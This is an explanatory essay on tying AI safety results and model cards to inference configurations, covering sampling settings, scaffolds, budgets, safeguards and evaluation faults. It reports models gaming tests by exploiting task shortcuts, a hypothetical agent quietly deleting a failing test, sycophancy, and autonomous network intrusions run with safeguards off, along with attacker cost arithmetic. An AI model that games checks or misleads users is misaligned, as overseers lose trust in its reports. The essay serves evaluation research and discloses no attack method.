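# Should Safety Evaluations and Model Cards Be Tied to Specific Inference Configurations?

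## What is an inference configuration, and how could a safety result be tied to one?

Safety evaluations test an AI model for properties that could lead to harm. Developers and outside researchers run them to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it tends to deceive the people it works for, and how well its protections resist attack. Developers usually publish the results when they release the model, in a document called a model card or system card.

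Engineers call running a trained model *inference*, and an inference configuration is everything besides the model that shapes its behaviour in use: the rule for choosing words, the standing instructions, the surrounding software, the limits on time and money, the safety filters, and the hardware. Each test runs the model under a particular configuration, but customers run it under many others, most of which nobody has tested. A reader of a model card may therefore wonder whether a result holds for the product they use. One remedy is to tie each result to the configuration that produced it, though what that would involve depends on the parts of the configuration and the kind of result.

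### From weights to a working product

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. To produce text, a computer splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a score for every token that could come next. Software separate from the weights then converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

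The decoding settings are the rules for picking each token. The best known is temperature, *T*. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), so a low temperature favours the highest-scoring token and a high one makes the others more likely. Suppose that after some borderline request only two tokens are possible, one that opens a refusal (score 2) and one that opens a compliant answer (score 1). The model refuses about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, so the model always refuses. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set share. With top-p at 0.7 and temperature at 1, the compliant opening is never picked. Stop sequences and output limits determine where the text ends, which can matter when the harmful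 part of an answer comes late.

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's input. It can set a tone, forbid topics or describe tools. Readers can learn little about the system prompt from a model's name. According to Anthropic's help page *System prompts*, Claude's apps start every conversation with one. Anthropic revises this prompt periodically, and the revisions do not apply to the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which is used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

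A model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that lets it act. Typically, the scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a command to run or a file to open. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input, and this repeats until the model finishes or hits a limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a harness that keeps a record of earlier steps and retries failed ones may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness.

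An inference configuration also includes a budget, which limits how many tokens, attempts, hours or dollars the model may use. The reasoning setting is part of this budget and governs how much text the model writes for itself before it answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then all *k* attempts succeed with probability *p^k*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three trials and about a 98% chance of succeeding in at least one. The 42% matters to a customer who needs reliable service, while the 98% matters to an attacker who needs an exploit to work only once. For that attacker, even a 5% success rate per attempt becomes about 64% over twenty attempts.

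Safeguards are protections against harmful use. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it is part of every copy of them. Input and output filters, monitors and access limits are separate from the weights, and an operator can tighten, loosen or remove them without changing the model. Two products can differ in access alone. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026 describe Claude Mythos 5.2 as offering the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, but only to organisations that pass a verification programme.

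The least visible part is the serving software, which runs the calculation on chips. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can affect the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20, subtracts 10^20, and returns 0, but returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of additions, so a user who sends the same question twice at temperature 0 may get different answers depending on how busy the server is. InfoQ (2025) reported larger faults at Anthropic, where three overlapping infrastructure bugs included a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour and a compiler fault that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

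An inference configuration also includes quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantization changes the weights themselves, since each is rounded to the nearest value available at the lower precision. But providers can quantize a model long after training and keep the old name, so for anyone reading a safety result it is effectively a setting.

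### One model, two deployments

Suppose a developer sells a model called Heron in two forms that share the same weights. Heron Chat answers questions from the public, and Heron Code works on software projects for hours at a time.

| Part of the configuration | Heron Chat | Heron Code |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1; at most 2,000 tokens per answer | Temperature 0.2; at most 60,000 tokens per step |
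| System prompt | Be friendly; send medical emergencies to a doctor | Finish the task; ask the user only when stuck |
| Scaffold and tools | Conversation history, web search | Loop with a command line, file editing, retries and summaries of earlier work |
| Budget | One answer, low reasoning setting | 5 million tokens or eight hours, high reasoning setting |
| Safeguards | Filter on every message in and out | Filter on the user's first request; monitor on commands |
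| Serving software | 8-bit weights | 16-bit weights |

The two configurations differ in every row. If the developer tests Heron in the chat configuration and finds that it cannot break into a simulated company network, the finding is true but nearly useless for assessing Heron Code, because the chat version had no command line to try with. Similarly, if Heron Chat refuses 99% of harmful requests, part of that figure is due to the filter on every message. In Heron Code, a harmful instruction may arrive in the middle of a job, inside a file that the model opens, which the input filter doesn't check.

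Differences of this kind occur in real products and can appear after release. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the company's coding agent and related products. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A bug in a cost-saving feature had discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt had limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The API was unaffected, so two customers could have been using Claude Opus 4.6 on the same afternoon with only one of them experiencing the problem.

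### What the evaluations claim

How well a safety result applies to a different configuration depends on the kind of claim it supports, and safety evaluations support at least three kinds.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. A success shows that it can, at least in the tested set-up. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the evaluators may not have found the set-up in which the model succeeds. The effort to find that set-up is called elicitation, and under-elicitation means that a test shows less than the model can do. OpenAI treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. Where scores are still climbing with a larger budget, it recommends that evaluators report performance under the tested harness and budget without claiming to have found the model's best possible performance. A success carries over to any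 configuration at least as generous as the tested one, but a failure, which is the result a developer would like to publish, may not hold in a more generous one.

Alignment evaluations test how a model *tends* to behave, for instance whether it lies or breaks instructions. Their results are rates across a set of situations, and a rate measured in one configuration sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate in another. If Heron Chat misleads users in one conversation out of 200, Heron Code might do so more often or less, since it has opportunities to mislead them that never come up in chat, such as quietly deleting a failing software test. Evaluators testing for a capability would look for the most powerful set-up, but it is not obvious that they should do the same for alignment. The set-up in actual use seems a more natural choice, but there are many of those. OpenAI's playbook leaves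 misalignment aside in a footnote that calls for more work on how harness choices affect such tests. This is a considerable gap for anyone hoping to apply one rule to all safety results.

Safeguard evaluations test whether protections hold against an attacker with a stated level of skill and resources. They test the configuration itself, so readers can't tell what was tested without a description of the filters and monitors. These evaluations need safeguards on, whereas capability evaluations work best with them off because a refusal can hide an ability. The card for Heron would therefore contain results from at least two configurations, even if the developer sold only one product.

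When a safety test measures a model's effect on people, the participants are part of the test conditions, and even a full list of settings such as temperature and tools doesn't describe them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effect on people, such as uplift studies, which compare how well participants do a task with and without the model. CSET cites a study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect the outcome than access to a language model was.

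### Where model cards and system cards came from

The original proposal for model cards already tied results to the conditions of testing. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page record to accompany each released model. They worried mainly that averages hid failures, such as face recognition working worse on darker-skinned women, so they wanted separate results for different groups of people. They also asked for results by "instrumentation" and "environment", because a face detector may do worse with another camera lens or in poor light. They wanted the card to list out-of-scope uses, such as using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens. They compared their proposal to TRIPOD, a reporting statement in medicine.

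One of Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards covered an early and a later version of a classifier of toxic comments. The early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did better, so they concluded that developers should update the card with every new release of the model. Tying updates to releases was reasonable in 2018, since a classifier that returns a score has few other parts that can change. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading accounts of results.

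System cards grew out of the complaint that a model is only one component of an AI system. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a pilot card for Instagram's feed ranking. Meta described the whole system because the same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. It conceded that such a card could not be definitive, because the system kept changing, and suggested that time stamps would partly help. OpenAI gave a similar reason to the NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, whose *AI System Disclosures* (2024) quotes the company's view that a system's effects depend partly on use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

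Developers have never agreed on standard names for these documents. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprints of Trust* that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google publishes mostly model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. A document's title is therefore a poor guide to whether its results apply to the model weights alone or to a finished product.

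### Reporting, limiting and retesting

People who want safety results tied to configurations may be asking for any of three things, each more demanding for developers than the last.

The mildest way to tie a result to a configuration is to *report* the settings. OpenAI's list of what evaluation reports should contain, for example, includes the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards; the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost; and the elicitation methods. Heron's developer would have to add about a page to its model card, mostly copied from the files that ran the tests. The headline could still be "Heron cannot carry out a network intrusion", and readers would have to check the settings to learn that Heron had no command line. Few people oppose reporting in principle. The main reservation is that describing filters precisely may help people get around them, and OpenAI's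 list makes an exception for security and confidentiality.

To *limit* the claim, the developer would now state in the headline that Heron, working in a loop with a command line and 5 million tokens, with safeguards off, completed none of 20 intrusion tasks. If it had tested only the chat version, it would have to state that it had no intrusion result for Heron Code. Two proposals take this approach. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends that alignment papers include a "scope-of-claim statement" naming the deployed configurations that the evidence supports. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) offers a scorecard that replaces the single score with a grid of results for each configuration and dimension of safety.

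A limited claim can cover more than one exact set-up. Given what Thinking Machines found about server load, an exact set-up may not even recur from one hour to the next. The developer could test Heron Code at several budgets and with several sets of tools, and claim the result for everything in between. This requires more testing at the start, but the claim will still apply after more later changes, provided that behaviour in between resembles behaviour at the tested points.

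The duty to *retest* when settings change is different because it continues after publication. If Heron's developer gave Heron Code a web browser and raised its budget to 50 million tokens, the intrusion result would lapse, and the developer would have to rerun the tests before relying on it. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a commentary by tairc, argues for a slightly weaker requirement, that the documents should show which other records need review when one layer of a system changes materially. Anthropic took on a roughly similar duty after its troubles with Claude Code, when it promised to run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to that product's system prompt. The promise concerned the quality of the product's work, not its safety, but it shows that a developer can regard retesting after a prompt edit as practical.

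Someone can accept a duty to report settings without accepting a duty to retest when they change. A developer can report every setting and leave others to judge which ones matter, but a duty to retest needs a theory of which changes matter, or it would treat a reworded greeting like a new browser. It also has to fit the pace of the work. If Heron's full set of tests takes three weeks and the coding team ships a change every week, a rule that voids results at every change would leave Heron Code permanently without a valid result. The rule could even do harm, because a developer that finds a hole in a filter should close it the same day, without having to weigh the repair against losing its safety result.

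The Claude Code episode partly supports this sceptic. The prompt line that hurt coding quality had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set after the complaints. So a developer can meet a duty to retest with tests that miss the problem. But the episode is also evidence against relying on reporting alone. Users could not have learned from a published list of settings that a bug was discarding the model's reasoning, because the developer did not yet know about it.

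Accepting limits on claims while refusing to retest is harder to defend. Once Heron Code has its browser, the old claim no longer covers it, and without new tests the developer is selling a product with no safety result. The developer can disclose this, run the tests, or show that the browser makes too little difference to matter. Whether it can ever show that depends on how much changes in settings affect results.

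## How much do test settings change measured dangerous capabilities?

The best measurements come from cybersecurity, where evaluators can rerun the same task under different settings and count how often a model gets into a practice network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, does much of this work on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The model has to work through a range alone, completing many linked steps and recovering when one fails. Budget and scaffold can change results on these tasks substantially, although some of the largest recorded changes came from faults in the test.

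### Larger budgets

OpenAI reports that when AISI raised the token budget in a cyber-range evaluation from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget tested. The typical gain may have been much smaller.

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular each ran part of their private test sets on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved at least once with 50 million tokens but never with 10 million, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models.

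Older models gained less from extra tokens. Many of them lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake, so the extra tokens mostly added cost. A finding that some setting doesn't matter may not hold for later models. In early 2025, an evaluator could have correctly shown that the token budget barely affected results, but this would no longer have been true for models released later that year.

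AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If *s*₀ is the success rate at budget *B*₀ and each doubling adds *d* points, the rate at budget *B* is

*s*(*B*) = *s*₀ + *d* · log₂(*B*/*B*₀).

AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The token budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If Heron Code, the invented coding agent from the previous section, followed the same trend, raising its budget from 5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 18 points to its success rate. Going from 30% to 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

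If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. An agent with a larger budget can do everything it did with the smaller one and then keep working, so its success rate should be at least as high, leaving aside sampling error and agents that waste the extra budget. Users with larger budgets should expect a higher rate, but the test doesn't show how much higher.

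A flat curve is more reassuring, but it shows only that the agent stopped improving with the scaffold tested. If the agent stopped improving because it forgets what it did an hour ago, a scaffold with better memory may let it improve further. AISI says it can't tell precisely how much of the effect it found comes from scaffold design and how much from the models.

The study also had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, though it had enough to show the trend. It covered only cyber tasks, and AISI notes that results from METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, suggest the gains may not continue for all software engineering. Cost is a weaker reason for small token budgets than it may seem, because AISI's attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The expense comes from running many attempts, and a hundred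 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000.

### Repeated attempts and the cost of a success

Evaluators can also use a budget for more attempts instead of longer ones. An exploit that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty independent attempts.

For judging a threat, the price of a success is often more useful than the rate. Irregular proposed *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Its expected value follows from a short argument. Let *N* be the average number of attempts needed for one success, when each succeeds with probability *p*. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the attacker is back at the start. So

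*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*.

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. At $10 an attempt and a 5% success rate, that is $200. An attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of succeeding would need to budget $590 for 59 attempts. A 5% success rate would sound low in a model card, even though $590 would deter few criminals.

The same arithmetic can compare short attempts with long ones. The table below uses AISI's illustrative figures and assumes that attempts are independent and always use up their budget.

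| Tokens per attempt | Success rate per attempt | Average tokens spent per success | Chance of at least one success from 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million | 72% (25 attempts) |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million | 62% (5 attempts) |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million | 30% (1 attempt) |

On these numbers, many short attempts do better than one long one. AISI expects cost per success to fall at first as the budget grows, because tiny budgets produce almost no successes, and then to rise, because extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Its measurements show this pattern. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, where they can estimate capability without overspending.

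That advice suits an evaluator who wants to know what an attack would cost, but it can mislead one who wants to know what a model can do. Under the logarithmic formula, if cost is proportional to budget, the cost per success is lowest where the success rate equals *d*/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the gain per doubling. In the example, that is a success rate of about 8%, at a budget of about 3 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at that budget would report 8% for a model that reaches 30% at 50 million tokens.

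A 5% average success rate implies a 64% chance of solving a task in twenty attempts only if every task has the same 5% chance. If the model always solves five of a hundred tasks and never solves the other 95, twenty attempts at each will still solve only five. If it solves half the tasks 10% of the time and never solves the other half, twenty attempts at each will solve about 44. This difference matters in practice for tasks like those that AISI's models solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens, because no number of short attempts may be enough for a task that takes a long one. To estimate the effect of repeated attempts, readers need success rates for each task at several token budgets rather than a single average.

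Failed tests are also weaker evidence of safety when an attacker can retry. Suppose Heron's developer makes 20 independent attempts at one intrusion task and all of them fail. At the 95% confidence level, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who wants to rule out success by a persistent attacker therefore needs many more attempts than the attacker is likely to make, or a different kind of evidence.

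### Changing the scaffold

A large token budget is of little use to an agent that loses track of its earlier work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an attempt of 50 million tokens far exceeds it. Scaffolds can address this with *compaction*, which condenses earlier steps and keeps what still matters for the task. AISI used a compaction tool in its study for this reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the scaffold used compaction, and concluded that a scaffold without it would fail to draw out some models' full capabilities. An evaluator who raised the budget without adding compaction might find no improvement and wrongly conclude that the budget was already large enough.

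Scaffolds also affect results outside cybersecurity. OpenAI cites the agent leaderboard HAL, where switching the scaffold to Claude Code on the benchmark CORE-Bench changed both measured performance and cost. Neither example supports a general figure for the effect of scaffolds, because the effect depends on what the old scaffold lacked and whether the task required it.

METR's work shows what happens when evaluators replace one competent scaffold with another. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To make models comparable, METR holds most of the set-up constant. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the original method, in which METR ran each model about eight times on every task and used one scaffold for most models, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview.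 METR now uses a small set of reusable scaffolds within each batch of estimates. A shared scaffold makes comparisons fair, but a particular model might perform better with a different one.

In January 2026 METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It also expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228. METR (2026) ran five models on the old tasks under both systems to separate the effects of the two changes.

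| Model | Time horizon under Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon under Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under Inspect runs from 71 to 437 minutes. When METR compared Vivaria and Inspect task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and METR thinks those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Even that difference mostly disappeared on the enlarged set of tasks, where o3 scored 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

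The new tasks affected the results more than the new software did. Between the two versions of the evaluation, GPT-5's published horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one GPT-4 model fell by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs. A reader who saw only the two GPT-5 figures could easily have mistaken the increase for progress in the model.

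METR's experience also shows that retesting older models is not always practical. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its earlier list. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed a substantially different scaffold, and some were too weak at release to affect the trend. METR ran two others on the new tasks with the old software just before their developer withdrew them. A safety result for a withdrawn model can lapse with no way to renew it, although this matters less if nobody can use the model any more.

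Whether a difference of 35% is large depends on how fast models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's horizons double about every 3.6 months, and report that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At that pace, GPT-4o's 35% drop equals about two months of progress. Such a difference would matter to a developer whose model sits just below a safety threshold, though a regulator deciding whether a model is twice as capable as last year's could ignore it.

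### A result that needs its conditions

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and, unlike on earlier ranges, left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

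The headline "AI model breaks into hardened company network" is accurate, but readers can't tell from it what risk the public product poses. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other conditions. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection. Because of a configuration error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly like an intruder who already had a foothold. They had no login details or internet access. The test network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

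The missing defenders and the extra access made the task easier than a real intrusion, while the lack of internet access probably made it harder. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", but also says it does not reflect performance in public use. Both statements are correct, because the result is a minimum only for what the models can do in that environment with safeguards off, not for what a member of the public could get out of the released product. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. The test is more informative about the permissive version, or about what stolen weights would allow, than about the version most customers use.

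Time and money were also part of the test conditions. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per solve for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title come from the single best run, which cost $50.

If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra's score would have dropped from 100% to at most 45%, because at least six of its eleven successful runs took 42.6 hours or more. GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half its runs. A limit of $200 per run would have had much the same effect. With either limit, readers would have seen a large gap in ability between two models that both succeeded every time when given enough time. AISI accepts that more time, more tokens or different prompting might also have changed the outcome of GPT-5.6 Sol's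 failed runs.

AISI plans to separate two of the conditions in the next version of the range by having one start outside the network and the other start with a foothold already inside. That will show how much the configuration error helped, which even careful reporting of the completed runs could not have shown.

### Telling gains from faults

With compaction or a larger budget, a model does things it did not do before. Other setting changes affect only whether a test detects what the model did. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found many cases of this second kind. Most of these benchmarks ask questions instead of letting a model act on a network, and four consist almost entirely of factual knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence of danger but good evidence of how a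 test can go wrong.

The largest effect of a decoding setting came from a stop sequence. One benchmark, RedSage-Bench, stopped generating text at the first new line. Qwen3.6 writes out some reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning contains a line break, so the model was cut off before it gave an answer. When the auditors let it finish and removed the reasoning before scoring, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points. Another benchmark, SecEval, limited answers to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because the scoring program found a few letters in the error messages that matched the right answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

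In a third case, the paper describing the CyberMetric benchmark specified random sampling at temperature 1, but the released program in effect always picked the most likely token. Someone relying on the paper would therefore have reported the wrong settings. For the small model Primus-Merged, the two configurations gave scores 40 points apart, and 274 of the 500 questions changed between right and wrong. The auditors attribute the gap mainly to whether the model followed the required answer format, not to what it knew.

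These are the worst cases, and each of the three affected only one of the ten models. Averages can therefore be misleading, since a stop sequence that is harmless for nine models can still wipe out the tenth's score. When Berriche and colleagues applied one consistent procedure to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

Faults in testing can also make a model look more capable than it is. On one task in the audit, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were right, and because the program ignored the other 998, it reported a score of 100%. METR's first results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded those successes. Correcting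 an error in the statistical model behind METR's estimates lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

To isolate scoring faults, Berriche and colleagues kept a model's outputs and scored them again under a different rule. Because the outputs are the same, any change in the score must come from the scoring. This takes little compute and works even for a model that its developer has withdrawn, as long as someone has kept the outputs. It can't settle cases such as the stop sequence, where the auditors had to generate new text. For those, someone has to read the outputs to determine whether the model gave a wrong answer, refused, or never got the chance to answer.

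Chance can produce results that look like gains or faults. In one round of testing, AISI found that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the weights) of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about a quarter of the time. The same checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, and AISI noted that capability can therefore jump without the release of a new model. A comparison of settings must therefore specify the exact weights and include enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance.

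Whether a setting counts as a fault also depends on what the test is meant to show. A score ruined by a stop sequence is worthless as a measure of what Qwen3.6 knows about cybersecurity. But if a company sold a product with that stop sequence, its customers would get empty answers, and the low score would describe the product correctly. Applying the score to another product or to the weights is dangerous, since an attacker could restore the model's abilities by deleting one line of a settings file. A developer that cites a low score as evidence of safety has to show that the limit that produced it will be present, and hard to remove, wherever people use the model.

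Outsiders can't easily check this from the documentation that benchmarks now provide. Berriche and colleagues looked at nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. They recommend that benchmark developers specify the settings in runnable code, because a written description can differ from the settings actually used, as CyberMetric's did.

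## How much do test settings change measured safety and alignment?

A larger budget or a better scaffold usually helps a model on a cyber range, so a developer can at least guess whether a capability result will rise or fall. Safety scores are harder to predict. The same scaffold can make one model more likely to flatter its users and another less likely, and rewording a prompt can reverse which of two models looks safer. The best measurements come from standard benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Evidence on deception and sabotage, which worry people more, is newer and more limited.

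### The same questions in four configurations

David Gringras, a physician at Harvard, tested six models for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, all available in February 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered four sets of questions directly and then through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

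The BBQ benchmark has short passages about people from different social groups. Some passages contain the answer to the question that follows, and for the others the unbiased choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA has questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. Gringras combined XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmless requests that sound dangerous with harmful ones. A model scores by answering the harmless requests and refusing the harmful ones. In the sycophancy set, users reveal their opinions before asking a question, and a model scores by resisting the pressure to agree when it chooses an answer.

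In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first may then revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls (workers) answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

| Benchmark | Safe answers, asked directly | Change with ReAct (points) | Change with multi-agent | Change with map-reduce |
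|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| All four pooled | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

A loss of 7.3 points means about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Much of the loss seems to be an unintended effect of the design. When a model split a multiple-choice question into sub-questions, it almost always left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, half of which started from a prompt with options, and found options in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. The workers were therefore answering open-ended questions, and the final call, which included the options, had to match the workers' answers to one of them.

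To test this explanation, Gringras reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions with the answer options added to every worker's prompt. Opus 4.6 gave 186 safe answers, compared with 157 under the original map-reduce prompts and 189 when asked directly. DeepSeek recovered about two thirds of its loss and GPT-5.2 two fifths, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the rerun doesn't show exactly how much the options alone contributed. Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause, because a prompt that only asked models to reason before answering changed scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

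Few customers type multiple-choice questions into a product, so they would rarely lose answer options this way, but they could lose other important details. If a user mentions a pregnancy and asks which painkiller to take, a scaffold that splits the request might pass on the question without the pregnancy. Gringras therefore recommends that auditors check how many safety-critical instructions reach the last calls in a chain. A scaffold's name isn't enough to predict its effect. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lowered the score by 28 points, while a map-reduce built with the popular framework LangChain, in which the workers also see the original question, lowered it by 4.

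ReAct and multi-agent both stayed within 2 points of direct questioning on average, a margin Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Both scaffolds keep the question intact. ReAct made a further call only when the model used a tool, in about a quarter of cases, so most ReAct answers came from a single call much like a direct one. However, only four of the twelve comparisons between a scaffold and direct questioning on a single benchmark met the 2-point margin.

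The critic in the multi-agent scaffold, which was prompted to look for biased answers among other faults, seems to have made models too cautious on BBQ. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% where the passage did not contain the answer, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% where it did. To test the effect of wording, Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With neutral instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points for every model. With instructions to search aggressively for bias, it fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Aggressive instructions about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy for all six, by up to 18.7 points for Llama 4. Adding a line about checking for bias to a system prompt may therefore change results more than adding three calls to the scaffold.

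### Opposite effects on different models

Map-reduce barely changed sycophancy on average. But the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus 4.6 went from the least sycophantic of the five models compared to the third least, behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2.

A scaffold's effect depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Without it, a developer could measure a scaffold's effect once and add it to every model's direct score. Adding the average change of 0.4 points to Opus 4.6's direct score predicts 49.4%, which is 17 points too high. For Llama 4, the same method predicts 11.4%, 18 points too low.

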